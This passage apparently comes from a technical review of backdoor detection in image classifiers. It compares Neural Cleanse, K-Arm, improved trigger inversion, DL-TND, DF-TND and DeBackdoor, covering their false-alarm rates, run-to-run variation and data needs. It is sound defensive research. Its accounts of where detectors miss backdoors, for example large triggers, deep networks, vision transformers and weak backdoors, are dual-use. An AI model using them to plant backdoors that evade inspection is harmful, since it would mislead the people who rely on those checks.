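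Under the same assumptions, limiting false alarms to 5% of clean models would require a threshold of about 2.6 for ten labels, 3.0 for 43 and 3.94 for 1,283. At 3.94, the test would have missed the backdoor in the infected YouTube Face model, which had an index of 3.91.

These assumptions predict 29 false alarms for the clean YouTube Face model, but it had none. If the assumptions held, the chance of this result would be less than one in a trillion, so the norms are not independent normal draws. The 63% therefore casts doubt on the reasoning behind the threshold but is not a measured error rate.

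One likely reason is the shape of the distribution. Quantities that cannot be negative often have a long tail of large values and a short tail of small ones. If trigger sizes do too, few clean labels would fall far below the median. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that the MAD also suits asymmetric distributions, which supports using it to measure spread but does not give the probability of an index above 2.

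Detection can also flag labels that resemble the target. In *Defense Against Multi-target Trojan Attacks* (2022), this often happened when the target was one of a group of similar traffic signs or faces. The paper's explanation is that the shortcut to the target label also makes nearby labels easier to reach. This could be why the infected YouTube Face model had 23 false labels and the clean one had none. The count also varied with the search method, as the faster version flagged only 9.

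Mask sizes can also differ considerably between labels in a model with no backdoor. In tests of classifiers built from CLIP, *CLIP-Inspector* reports that the label treated as the target in the clean model had a mask norm of about 9,875, some 7,500 below the others. In the attacked models, the gap was about 13,000 to 20,000.

### Measured false alarms

Estimating the false-alarm rate requires many clean models of the same kind. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) trained 25 clean 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and ran Neural Cleanse on them with four combinations of settings, using 100 clean images per class. For comparison, it ran the same four versions on 25 models with a faint image-wide trigger that worked on images from every class except the target.

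| Norm used | Weight λ on mask size | Success rate required | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.5 | 80% | 16% | 100% |
| L2 | 1.5 | 80% | 28% | 100% |
| L1 | 1.0 | 80% | 24% | 100% |
| L1 | 1.5 | 50% | 4% | 88% |

The first three false-alarm rates are close to the 21% that the simple calculation gives for ten labels, though this may be a coincidence. With 25 models, each false alarm changes the rate by four percentage points, so the differences between the first three rows could be chance. The last row suggests a trade-off, since setting the search's target success rate to only 50% reduced the false alarms, but the test then missed 12% of the backdoors. Wang and colleagues, who used a 99% target, had found that detection was not sensitive to this setting.

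When an attacker had trained the backdoor on images from a single class, the highest indices of infected models overlapped with those of clean models, and no threshold separated the two groups. *Pick your Poison* measures such overlap by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The paper trained 20 CIFAR-10 models for each number of poisoned images, with a three-by-three-pixel patch as the trigger. With 20 poisoned images, the trigger already worked 99% of the time, but the paper's own improved detector had an AUC of only 0.80, and Neural Cleanse did worse. The AUC is useful for comparing detectors because it does not depend on a threshold, but a tester with one model still has to choose a threshold, as Qiu and colleagues point out in criticizing another detector.

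A fairer threshold would take the number of comparisons into account. *Detection of Backdoors* does this in its own method, which searches for a small change for every pair of source and target labels and takes the reciprocal of its size, so that small changes give large values. Let G be the distribution of these values in the absence of a backdoor, N their number and r the largest of them. The probability that chance alone would produce a value at least as large as r is

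p = 1 − G(r)^N

The method classifies a model as infected if p is below 0.05. It leaves out the largest values when estimating G because they might come from a backdoor. It raised no false alarms on the 25 clean models. This may be partly because its search is different and gives 90 values for ten labels, while Neural Cleanse gives ten. *UMD* (2023) combines the MAD with a similar correction for the number of comparisons, and also excludes suspicious values when estimating what is normal.

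### Deeper networks and vision transformers

Qiu and colleagues also recorded Neural Cleanse's verdicts in their tests of deeper networks. For each of four architectures, they trained one clean and one backdoored model on CIFAR-10 and another such pair on GTSRB traffic signs, 16 models in all. The triggers covered 3.5% of the image, well within the range of sizes that Neural Cleanse had detected on traffic signs in the 2019 tests.

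| Architecture | Layers | Parameters | Verdicts on CIFAR-10 | Verdicts on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 19 | 39.0 million | Both correct | Both flagged |
| ResNet101 | 101 | 42.5 million | Both passed | Both flagged |
| Inceptionv4 | 150 | 41.2 million | Both passed | Both passed |
| ResNeXt152 | 152 | 33.2 million | Both passed | Both passed |

The index distinguished the backdoored model from the clean one only for VGG19 on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse missed five of the eight backdoors and flagged two of the eight clean models, so 9 of the 16 verdicts were correct, one more than expected from random guessing.

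The gap between the clean and the backdoored index shrank as the networks became deeper. The number of parameters does not explain this, because the deepest network has the fewest. Depth does not fully explain it either, since the test also failed to separate the two VGG19 models on traffic signs. With only one model of each kind, retraining might change some of these verdicts. Qiu and colleagues still considered Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three detectors they examined.

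Vision transformers differ more fundamentally from the networks of 2019. They cut an image into square tiles and use self-attention to relate the tiles to one another. In *We must protect the Transformers*, Raj, Roy and colleagues backdoored two convolutional networks, two pure transformers (ViT and DeiT) and two hybrids.

| Backdoored model | Type | Index on GTSRB | Index on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
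| Six-layer CNN | Convolutional | 2.89 | 2.17 |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 2.18 | 3.09 |
| ConViT | Hybrid | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Compact Transformer | Hybrid | 2.45 | 2.75 |
| ViT | Transformer | Wrong label | 1.71 |
| DeiT | Transformer | Wrong label | 1.31 |

Neural Cleanse failed on both pure transformers. On the traffic signs it picked the wrong label because several labels had very small masks. The two norms listed for ViT are 0.81 and 0.819, on a different scale from the 2019 paper, so a difference of about 1% decided which label looked infected. Another run could easily reverse that result.

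Some of the successful detections were also only slightly above the threshold of 2. All six infected models in the 2019 paper had an anomaly index above 3, but only one did here. The index for ResNet-18 on traffic signs would have fallen below 2 if the target label's distance from the median had been 9% smaller.

Raj and colleagues also tracked the norms during the search. In the small convolutional network, the target label stood out after the first third of the run. The hybrids took longer, and the pure transformers longer still. If this holds in general, the shortcut of stopping most searches early is risky for transformers. They hypothesize that the delay occurs because a trigger can spread over several tiles. They describe the study as work in progress. They used their own rewritten version of Neural Cleanse and reported no anomaly indices for clean models, so the false-alarm rate on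 transformers remains unknown.

*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) adapted several backdoor-removal methods to a vision transformer and concluded that many of them might do better with more careful adaptation. The same could be true of detection methods, which is a reason for caution about such comparisons. But as the paper also argues, a customer who pays someone else to train a network is unlikely to have the expertise to adapt these methods.

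### Poor settings or a poor method?

The developers of Neural Cleanse have noticed several cases in which an incorrect configuration led to poor detection and repair, and they offer to help users whose results fall far short of the published ones. Users can change settings such as the learning rate, the batch size, the number of images and steps, and the starting weight on mask size. The developers expect most of their own values to work for other tasks too.

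At least one unfavourable comparison may involve such a mistake. *Detection of Backdoors* fixed λ at 1.5 in three of its four versions and cited the published code for this default, but in that code 1.5 is the factor by which λ rises during the run, not its value. A fixed λ can leave the mask too large for one label and make the search fail for another. Some searches in the experiment did fail, as the mask grew to its upper limit without reaching the required success rate. The researchers discarded the norms from those searches because they would have distorted the median. The false-alarm rates of 4 to 28% therefore come from a modified Neural Cleanse.

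The failures in deep networks are harder to dismiss in this way, since Qiu and colleagues worked from the published code. Settings that suit an eight-layer network may still not suit one with 152 layers. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) reports that Neural Cleanse detected on average 20.59% of backdoors with a trigger shaped like a reversed Greek lambda and 13.16% of those with a random rectangular pattern. It did better when the trigger was always in the same place. These averages alone do not show how much of the failure came from the settings.

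Even if bad settings explain many of the failures, they are a serious problem for a tester. Someone testing an unknown model has no reason to doubt an index of 1.5, whereas a researcher who planted the backdoor knows it is wrong and can look for the mistake.

A tester can reduce this risk by practising on a model with a known backdoor. *Pick your Poison* used this method to choose settings for the defences it compared. For each dataset, architecture and amount of trusted data, it planted a BadNets trigger using the defender's trusted images, tried a grid of settings, and kept the combination that worked best. Success on the practice model does not guarantee that the search will find a different trigger. But if the search fails even there, a low index on the model under test is very weak evidence that the model is clean.

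### What to report

In the 2019 paper, the curves showing how the index falls with larger triggers or more infected labels are averages over ten rounds. The paper does not report how much the rounds varied, or whether each was a new search or a newly trained model. An average index of 2.5 could come from ten runs that all scored about 2.5, or from five at 1.5 and five at 3.5. In the second case, a tester who runs the search once has an even chance of missing the backdoor.

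A tester should therefore run the search with several random seeds and report the number of runs, the lowest and highest index, how many runs had an index above 2, and whether those runs flagged the same label. The tester should also report the norm for each label, because an index of 1.8 may come from a poor search for one label or from a wide spread among the others. Each search's success rate should be included too, since the published code returns a mask even when the search has failed.

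A study of the detector itself also needs several trained models, both clean and backdoored. Repeating the search on one model shows how much the search varies, but not how often the method raises false alarms on other clean models. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), which presents a different detector, reported 12 false alarms on 48 clean models, covering three seeds and four architectures for each dataset. Repairing the wrongly flagged models lowered their accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average and by 4.7 at worst. For Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues reported that repairing falsely flagged labels lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

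The settings to report include the code version, the required success rate, the starting value of λ and the rule for changing it, the number of steps and clean images, and any early stopping. The tester should also fix the threshold and the number of runs in advance. If each run had an independent 16% chance of a false alarm, a tester who ran the search five times and reported only the highest index would flag a clean model 58% of the time. Runs on the same model are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, though still higher than for a single run.

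## Changes to the search that give more consistent triggers

The simplest way to reduce the role of chance is to run the trigger search for each label several times from different random starts and keep the smallest mask that works. That mask is usually closer to the smallest possible one than the result of a single run. Some researchers have instead redesigned the search.

### Several random starts

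Restarting the search for the infected label's trigger makes it less likely that every run gets stuck at a large patch. If each run gets stuck 30% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that five runs all get stuck is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Restarts help much less if nearly every run gets stuck, as may happen in very deep networks.

Taking the smallest norm from five runs tends to lower the norms of the uninfected labels too. Suppose these norms average 60, with a standard deviation of 10 between labels and 5 between runs of the same label. In a model with many labels, an infected label with a norm of 20 then has an anomaly index of about 3.6. With the best of five runs, the average for the uninfected labels drops to about 54 and their spread hardly changes, so the index falls to about 3.2. If a single run for the infected label gets stuck at a norm of 40, the index is only 1.8.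 Restarts therefore lower the index slightly when a single run would have worked, but they prevent most of the low values caused by stuck runs.

The tester has to restart the search the same number of times for every label. Extra runs for only the most suspicious label would lower its norm without changing the median, which could make a clean label look infected.

Giving every label the same number of restarts can still raise a false alarm if one clean label has an unusually small patch that a single run would normally miss. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar problem in many models, where searching every label to the end found small natural features that behaved like triggers for clean labels. In a clean traffic-sign model, for instance, a few pixels resembling the central symbol of one sign made the model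 mistake a similar sign for that one.

Computing time grows in proportion to the number of starts. Wang and colleagues needed 5.2 hours for 1,283 labels, which would become 26 hours with five starts per label. The 17 days for their largest models would become 85. Several graphics cards can share the work, but the total computation stays the same.

### K-Arm: choosing which labels to search

Shen and colleagues' own method, K-Arm, divides computing time unevenly among the labels. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each label is a machine, and each play is a short stretch of the usual mask-and-pattern search. A play ends when the search finds a smaller trigger that still works on more than 99% of the images, or after ten passes over the images without finding one.

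Every label first gets two such rounds. After that, K-Arm picks a label at random 30% of the time and otherwise takes the one with the highest score:

A = (|M₁| − |M|) / t + β / |M|

|M₁| is the norm of the label's first working mask, |M| is its current norm, t is the time spent on the label so far, and β is a constant of 100,000. (The paper reverses the two norms in the first term, but its text makes clear that fast shrinking should raise the score.) If one label's norm has fallen from 4,000 to 2,000 in 10 seconds, its score is 200 + 50 = 250. If another's has fallen from 1,500 to 1,000 in 20 seconds, its score is 25 + 100 = 125. The first label gets the next round, although its mask is twice as large.

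K-Arm corrects a weakness in Wang and colleagues' shortcut, which drops most labels after a brief search. Shen and colleagues tracked 100 backdoored models from each of the first four TrojAI rounds. They found that the target label had the smallest mask in only 60 to 70% of the models after the first two rounds of the search. The share rose to about 90% with K-Arm. In the remaining 10%, the target label never came first.

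The main comparison used 3,231 TrojAI models, including clean models and models with polygon-shaped patch triggers. The full Neural Cleanse search finished only in round 1, where it correctly classified 72% of the models and took 624 seconds per model. In the later rounds, where some backdoors work on only one source class, it would have needed more than 30,000 seconds per model.

| TrojAI round | Neural Cleanse with shortcut | K-Arm | K-Arm with label screening and symmetry check |
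|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 90% | – |
| 2 | 51% | 76% | 89% |
| 3 | 58% | 79% | 91% |
| 4 | 55% | 82% | 89% |

The symmetry check accounts for much of the improvement in rounds 2 to 4, but it is unrelated to variation between runs. It compares the patch that turns class A into class B with the patch that turns B into A. If both are small, the two classes probably just look alike, whereas a backdoor usually works in one direction. Such natural weaknesses are common enough that *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the programme's main findings. The report still calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger.

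Most of the time saved comes from K-Arm's screening step, which keeps only labels that already score fairly high on clean images of other classes. It works on the assumption that training with poisoned images raises the target label's score even when the trigger is absent. For ImageNet models, screening cut the number of candidate labels from 1,000 to 20. On seven ImageNet models with a Trojan Attack backdoor and seven clean ones, K-Arm with screening classified all 14 correctly and took 224 seconds per model. Neural Cleanse classified 71% correctly and took about 61 hours per model.

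K-Arm is less likely to miss a target label whose search starts slowly, but each search still begins at random and can get stuck. The random choice of labels also adds a new source of variation. Uninfected labels get fewer steps, so their masks stay larger than they would after a full search. This avoids some false alarms, but it makes the mask norms unsuitable for the usual comparison with the median. K-Arm therefore flags a model if its smallest norm is below a fixed threshold, 300 for TrojAI models and 350 for ImageNet.

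A fixed threshold is unaffected by the spread among clean labels, but the tester must know roughly how small a trigger should be for the task. The triggers recovered from the two Trojan face models of 2019 had norms of 311 and 574, so a threshold of 350 would have caught only the first, even though those models take images of the same size as standard ImageNet models. Shen and colleagues leave large triggers to future work.

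### Replacing the mask and pattern

Giving a label more search time helps little if the search is stuck in a local optimum. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) trace many of these local optima to the multiplication of mask and pattern. They ran Neural Cleanse ten times on a clean CIFAR-10 model, looking for a patch that makes the model classify planes as dogs. Many of the mask values ended up between 0 and 0.1, so the patch slightly tinted much of the image. These faint changes were hard to remove because the success rate dropped quickly once fewer than about 150 pixels remained.

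Their search has no mask. It adds a brightening and a darkening to each colour value of each pixel. With s(b) = ½(tanh(b) + 1), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, the changed image is

x′ = clip(x + 255 · s(b⁺) − 255 · s(b⁻))

where "clip" keeps colours within the legal range. The search minimises

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + α · Σ [max s(b⁺/10) + max s(b⁻/10)]

The sum is over all pixels, and each maximum is over the three colour channels. The weight α changes during the run according to the success rate, much like λ in Neural Cleanse.

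The two variables matter because tanh is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. A single variable for both brightening and darkening would put "no change" at the steepest point, where the optimiser cannot easily settle. When Tao and colleagues tried a single variable, all ten runs changed all 1,024 pixels in the image. With two variables, "no change" lies on a flat part of both curves, so a pixel can drop out of the trigger and stay out, though it can return if that lowers the loss.

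For the plane-to-dog patch, ten runs of the new search produced triggers that changed 38.7 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 5.1. This is a rare direct measurement of how much an inversion method varies between starts, but Tao and colleagues give no comparable figure for Neural Cleanse. They report one Neural Cleanse trigger that changed 725 pixels and worked on 66% of unseen images, while theirs changed 39 pixels and worked on 83%.

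The count of changed pixels favours the new method, because Neural Cleanse minimises total overwriting rather than the number of pixels. If the 725 pixels had an average mask value of 0.05, the mask's L1 norm would be only about 36. The success rates are a fairer comparison. Over all pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, Neural Cleanse's patches worked on 65.5% of unseen images and the new method's patches on 78.2%. For eight pairs of ImageNet classes, the rates were 42% and 62%, and the new search took less than half the time.

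All these patches came from clean models. To test detection, Tao and colleagues put their search into K-Arm and ran it on 100 TrojAI models from each of rounds 2, 3 and 4. Accuracy stayed at 85% in round 2, and rose from 91% to 92% in round 3 and from 87% to 89% in round 4. The overall gain is three more models classified correctly out of 300, which could easily be chance.

The difference was larger for WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warp of the whole image. Tao and colleagues tested one published WaNet model for each of four datasets, with the usual threshold of 2.

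| Dataset | Index with Neural Cleanse | Index with the new search |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.51 | 3.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.74 | 2.25 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| CelebA (faces) | 1.03 | 3.04 |

The researchers believe that the networks had also learned simple features such as curly lines, which a small patch can imitate. But without indices for matching clean models, it is unclear how often the new search would raise false alarms.

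Removing the product of mask and pattern eliminates one cause of local optima, but it doesn't stop a network from responding to many different triggers. The new search also assumes that the trigger changes few pixels and can be reproduced by adding or subtracting the same amounts in every image. This works for a white square, since adding 255 turns any pixel white. An opaque grey square is harder to reproduce, because the amount that turns a dark pixel grey would turn a lighter one white.

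### Asking for several connected triggers

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*, accept that one search may find the wrong trigger and look for three different ones. MESA tries to learn the whole set of working triggers, whereas their method runs an ordinary search three times and penalises each run for repeating an earlier result. It minimises

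L = L_flip + λ₁ · L_div + λ₂ · L_topo + R

L_flip is the model's output for the image's original label, so the search pushes the image away from that label without specifying a new one. L_div is the negative of the total distance between the current patch and the earlier ones. R penalises masks that are large or widely spread. The weights are λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10.

L_topo favours a mask in one piece. It treats the mask as a landscape in which high values are hills. Each peak except the highest adds a penalty equal to the square of the drop from that peak to the highest pass that connects it to a higher peak. For example, two peaks of 0.9 and 0.6, separated by a pass at 0.1, give a penalty of (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25. The search can reduce this penalty by flattening the lower hill or by raising the pass until the two hills join. With this term, the search took about 30 iterations to find a reasonable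 trigger, compared with about 50 without it.

Hu and colleagues then describe each trigger by its size, position, number of pieces and effect on the model, and feed these features to a small network trained on models known to be clean or backdoored. The table gives the resulting AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.57 | 0.88 |
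| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| TrojAI round 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI round 2 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| TrojAI round 3 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| TrojAI round 4 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

Most of this advantage comes from the trained network. When Hu and colleagues replaced it with the median-based test that Neural Cleanse uses, their AUC in round 4 fell from 0.92 to 0.63, only 0.05 above Neural Cleanse. They call all the methods' results in this setting unsatisfactory and argue that detectors will have to learn from labelled examples. A customer with a single model may not have any examples that resemble that model.

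The scores for Neural Cleanse are also uncertain. In round 1, Hu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.50, but Shen and colleagues measured 0.73. The two groups tested differently, and a gap this large is a reason to distrust small differences between the published scores of detectors.

The better triggers improve the trained network's performance. In round 4, dropping the connectedness term lowered the AUC from 0.92 to 0.89, and using a single trigger without the diversity term gave 0.85. The second test removed both the diversity term and the extra runs, so three ordinary restarts might have done as well as three runs with the diversity term. Hu and colleagues did not report that comparison.

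Hu and colleagues' method searches for three triggers, which reduces the risk that the result depends on one unlucky run, but the three can still differ from one random start to the next. Its connectedness term discourages scattered masks, but also works against triggers with separate parts, such as the text and symbol in Trojan Watermark. Colour filters have no patch to connect, so Hu and colleagues had to build a separate search for them.

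### Better starting points

Another option is to replace the random start. In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) first compute a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that pushes many images towards a chosen label. They build it up from zero, image by image, then use it as the starting mask and pattern for a search similar to Neural Cleanse. In one of their examples, Neural Cleanse barely changed its random starting pattern over the whole run, as expected from its weak colour gradients.

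On 100 CIFAR-10 models with patch triggers of 2×2 or 3×3 pixels, the new starting point raised the number of detected backdoors from 93 to 98. Neither method flagged any of the 50 clean models. On larger images, the new search took 267 seconds per model, compared with 1,154 for Neural Cleanse. The starting point can still vary, because it depends on the chosen images and their order instead of on random colours. The new starting point helps only if the perturbation leads towards the backdoor rather than towards natural features of the target class.

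*DeBackdoor* (2025) keeps the random start but uses simulated annealing, which makes random changes to the trigger and sometimes accepts a change that makes it worse. This lets the search leave a local optimum that would trap gradient descent. But the tester has to decide in advance which kind of trigger to look for. That choice matters because *BEAGLE* (2023) found that inversion methods that work for one attack may fail for another.

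### Variation from retraining

Even a search that always returned the same trigger for a given model could give different results after the model is retrained. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) measured variation between training runs for four attacks on CIFAR-10, using five seeds each. For three of the attacks, accuracy and attack success rate changed by less than half a percentage point between seeds. Several measures of how conspicuous the backdoor was inside the network typically varied by 1.4 to 6.9% (standard deviation divided by mean), and two others by about 17%.

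These figures show that models with nearly identical accuracy and attack success can differ noticeably internally. The WaNet comparison used one model per dataset, so retraining could change its result. However, none of these measures is a mask norm, so the figures do not apply directly to Neural Cleanse.

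## How much clean data the search needs

Neural Cleanse also depends on the clean images the tester gives it. If there are too few, the search can find patches that work only on those images, and these patches may hide a backdoor. The 2019 tests of Neural Cleanse used hundreds or thousands of images per model. Some later detectors need only a few dozen, or none.

### What the images do

The search minimises its loss over all the clean images together, so a single patch has to change the classification of nearly every one. Changing a few pixels may make a network classify one stop sign as "yield", but the same change will rarely work on thousands of different signs. A patch that works on all of them has to use either the attacker's backdoor or strong features of the "yield" sign, which cover much more of the image than the backdoor's trigger.

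Write δ_S(y) for the smallest mask norm that sends every image in a set S to the label y. If S is part of a larger set S′, then

δ_S(y) ≤ δ_S′(y)

because any patch that works on all of S′ also works on S. Removing images can therefore lower the smallest possible norm but cannot raise it. The 99% success target weakens this rule slightly. With 1,000 images, ten may resist the patch, but with 50 images none may, since one failure is already 2%.

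The uninfected labels' norms have more room to shrink because the infected label's norm is already small. In the earlier ten-label example, the infected label had a norm of 20, the others ranged from 48 to 75, and the anomaly index was 3.76. Suppose a search with very few images cuts the nine uninfected norms to a third, between 16 and 25, but lowers the infected label's norm only to 14. The index is then 1.64, and the model passes as clean. If all ten norms had shrunk by the same factor, the index would have stayed the same.

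A small sample also makes the result depend more on which images are in it. A clean label can get an unusually small patch because the tester's 30 images were easy to push towards that label, and this can cause a false alarm.

The search can overfit a few images because it adjusts so many values. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, it adjusts 1,024 mask values and 3,072 colour values, and for one of 224 by 224 pixels, about 200,000 values in total. The size penalty keeps the patch small, but it doesn't make the chosen pixels more likely to work on other images. *DISTIL* (2025) describes a related problem, that searches over individual pixels often end in adversarial noise, which fools the network without using a backdoor and so causes false alarms on clean models.

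It is unclear how much this matters for Neural Cleanse, because Wang and colleagues did not test progressively smaller samples and no one appears to have published measurements of the mask norms as the number of images falls.

### Checking a recovered trigger on other images

A tester can detect this kind of overfitting by testing the recovered trigger on images left out of the search. These images should all come from other classes, since an image that already belongs to the candidate label needs no patch. If the trigger works on 99% of the search images but only 60% of the held-out images, it is mostly fitted to the search images.

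The check also needs a reasonable number of images. If a trigger works on all of 30 new images, the tester can only be 95% confident that its true success rate is above 90%. To be equally confident that the rate is above 99%, the tester needs about 300 images without a failure.

The problem seems to occur in practice. In Tao and colleagues' tests of clean CIFAR-10 models, the patches that Neural Cleanse found worked on only 65.5% of unseen images.

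If the triggers for many labels fail on new images, their norms are too small and the median is too low. A low anomaly index is then poor evidence that the model is clean. Testing the triggers on new images may still help reveal a backdoor, because a trigger that uses a real one should keep working. If one label's small trigger works well on new images and most others don't, that label is suspicious even if its norm is not an outlier. Xiang and colleagues' test for two-label models, which used 20 clean images per class, relies on a similar difference in how well triggers transfer between images.

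The tester can also repeat the search with 50, 100, 200 and 400 images, and should use several random starts at each sample size. If the norms keep rising as the sample grows, the smaller samples were not enough. If they level off, more images would probably change little.

### The sample sizes of 2019

Wang and colleagues first ran the search for the four BadNets models on training sets ranging from 5,850 images (PubFig) to 375,645 (YouTube Face). Because many users have only some test data, the researchers then repeated the detection on all six infected models and their clean counterparts using half of each test set, and kept the other half to check the recovered triggers.

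| Model | Labels | Images in the search | Images per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 5,000 | 500 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 6,315 | 147 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 32,075 | 25 |
| PubFig | 65 | 325 | 5 |
| Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 5,000 | about 2 |

Neural Cleanse again classified all the models correctly. The paper reports the indices and norms from this test, but not how often the recovered triggers worked on the other half of the images.

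Each search uses images from all the labels together, so even five images per label, or two, add up when there are many labels. For PubFig, each patch had to flip about 320 faces from other classes. The total number of images therefore matters more than the number per label, although a sample that leaves out some classes could miss the ones that are hardest to flip.

On PubFig, 325 images were enough for a white square in a fixed corner, but this result doesn't show whether a more complicated trigger would need more, or whether 50 would have been enough for this one. For the two Trojan models, Wang and colleagues did not know how the original researchers had split the data, so they drew a test set of 10,000 images at random from the full dataset. The models may have been trained on some of these images.

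### Detection with a few images per label

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, proposed a data-limited detector, DL-TND, for testers with only a few images. They are a different group from the one that developed Neural Cleanse. DL-TND also uses a mask and a pattern, but it compares two kinds of change and ignores the size of the result.

For each candidate label, the method first looks for one patch that makes the network give any wrong label to all images from the other classes, without changing how it classifies images that already have the candidate label. Then, for each image from the other classes, it searches for a separate patch that makes the network assign the candidate label. In both searches, a penalty on the mask norm keeps the patches small.

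If the candidate is the attacker's target, both searches should find the same shortcut. To test this, the method adds the shared patch to an image and records the activations in the network's second-to-last layer, then does the same with the image's own patch. It then calculates the cosine similarity of the two sets of activations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. In one backdoored model, the similarities for the target label clustered near 1, while those for the other labels were spread around 0. The method flags a label if, for example, the median similarity over all its images exceeds a threshold.

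This makes the sample size less of a problem, because a patch that is too small does not by itself affect the verdict. The search still needs more than one image. With a single image, the shared patch would only have to work on that image, so it could resemble the image's own patch even in a clean model.

The paper describes one image per class as sufficient, but its main experiments used five per class for CIFAR-10 and a nine-class version of ImageNet, and two per class for traffic signs. The search for a shared patch therefore used between 40 and 84 images from other classes. The researchers trained 85 backdoored and 85 clean networks, with dots, crosses, triangles and watermarks as triggers, and ran Neural Cleanse for comparison.

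| Dataset | Images per class for DL-TND | DL-TND: clean models passed | DL-TND: backdoors detected | Neural Cleanse: clean models passed | Neural Cleanse: backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 22 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| GTSRB | 2 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| ImageNet, 9 classes | 5 | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Total | | 84 of 85 | 82 of 85 | 54 of 85 | 48 of 85 |

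Neural Cleanse classified 102 of the 170 models correctly, or 60%, compared with 98% for DL-TND. Network depth is unlikely to be the main reason for the lower accuracy, because Neural Cleanse did about as well on AlexNet, which has only eight layers, classifying 28 of 48 models correctly. Too few images or unsuitable settings could explain the result, but the comparison did not vary either of them.

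The results in the table use a similarity threshold of 0.7, which suits these models but might not suit others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tried the median-based outlier test that Neural Cleanse uses, and DL-TND still did much better. The method was less reliable for weak backdoors, with the AUC falling from 0.99 to 0.82 when the trigger worked only 30% of the time.

Artificial brain stimulation (ABS), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2019, needs only one image per label. It changes the activation of individual neurons and looks for any that push the output strongly towards one label whatever the image shows. Then it tries to reconstruct a trigger that activates those neurons. Few images are enough because the method identifies candidate neurons before it searches for a trigger. However, it has to examine all the neurons, and *DeBackdoor* points out that ABS assumes a small group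 of them carries the backdoor.

### Detection without clean images

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also built a version that needs no clean images, DF-TND. It starts from arbitrary pictures or random noise and searches for a mask and pattern that activate the second-to-last layer as strongly as possible. The search also adjusts how much each neuron counts, so that it can concentrate on the neurons that respond most. For each label, the method then measures how much the change has raised the label's score:

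L_k = average of [score of k after the change − score of k before it]

In a backdoored network, a strong response in this layer often comes from a pattern that resembles the trigger, so the target label's score rises far more than the other labels' scores. In tests on ten backdoored and ten clean networks with 1,000 starting images, DF-TND had an AUC of at least 0.99, whether it started from real images or noise. For weak backdoors that worked 30% of the time, the AUC was only 0.70.

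DeepInspect, another method from 2019, creates substitutes for the missing clean data. It reconstructs images from the model's responses and trains a generator to produce triggers for them. Like Neural Cleanse, it then judges the model by the size of the triggers, so it still depends on one trigger being unusually small. Its results can also be less reliable if the reconstructed images are unlike real ones.

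For each label, MM-BD searches for any input, realistic or not, that maximises the margin between that label's score and the next highest score, instead of searching for a trigger to add to images. Training with a trigger tends to make the target label's maximum margin unusually large, so the method tests whether the largest of these margins is an outlier. It needs no images because the search can start from random inputs, but it returns no trigger that a tester could inspect or use to repair the model.

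Detectors that need no clean data may work well on small research models but fail elsewhere. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) tested such detectors on more than 30,000 models. Existing methods failed on most pre-trained models, and the researchers warn of a false sense of security. Their improvements helped, but serious weaknesses remained until they also measured how fast the search converges. They list problems that remain unresolved even with this added signal.

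### DeBackdoor and its 32 images

*DeBackdoor* needs only 32 clean images, which is 0.06% of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. It requires access only to the model's output probabilities, not its internals.

Neural Cleanse fixes the success rate at about 99% and looks for the smallest trigger. *DeBackdoor* does the opposite: it limits the trigger's size in advance and looks for the one with the highest success rate. To compare two candidates that flip the same number of images, it uses a smoothed success rate. Let d(x) be the probability that the model gives to the target label for a triggered image, minus the highest probability of any other label. The score is the average over the images of

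1 / (1 + e^(−λ·d(x)))

where λ sets how sharply the score changes near d(x) = 0. An image on the boundary between two labels contributes one half, and it contributes more as the target label pulls ahead. The search can thus notice an improvement before any image changes its label. By default, the method reports a backdoor if the best trigger scores above 95%, so it does not have to compare the labels with one another.

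Limiting the trigger's size makes it harder to overfit to a few images, but overfitting can still occur, and it would make a trigger for a clean label look more successful than it is. With 32 images, each one accounts for about three percentage points of the measured success rate. A trigger with a true success rate of 90% would flip at least 31 of 32 randomly chosen images about 16% of the time. Such lucky results become more likely because the search tries thousands of triggers and keeps the best ones. Testing the final trigger on fresh images would reveal this overfitting.

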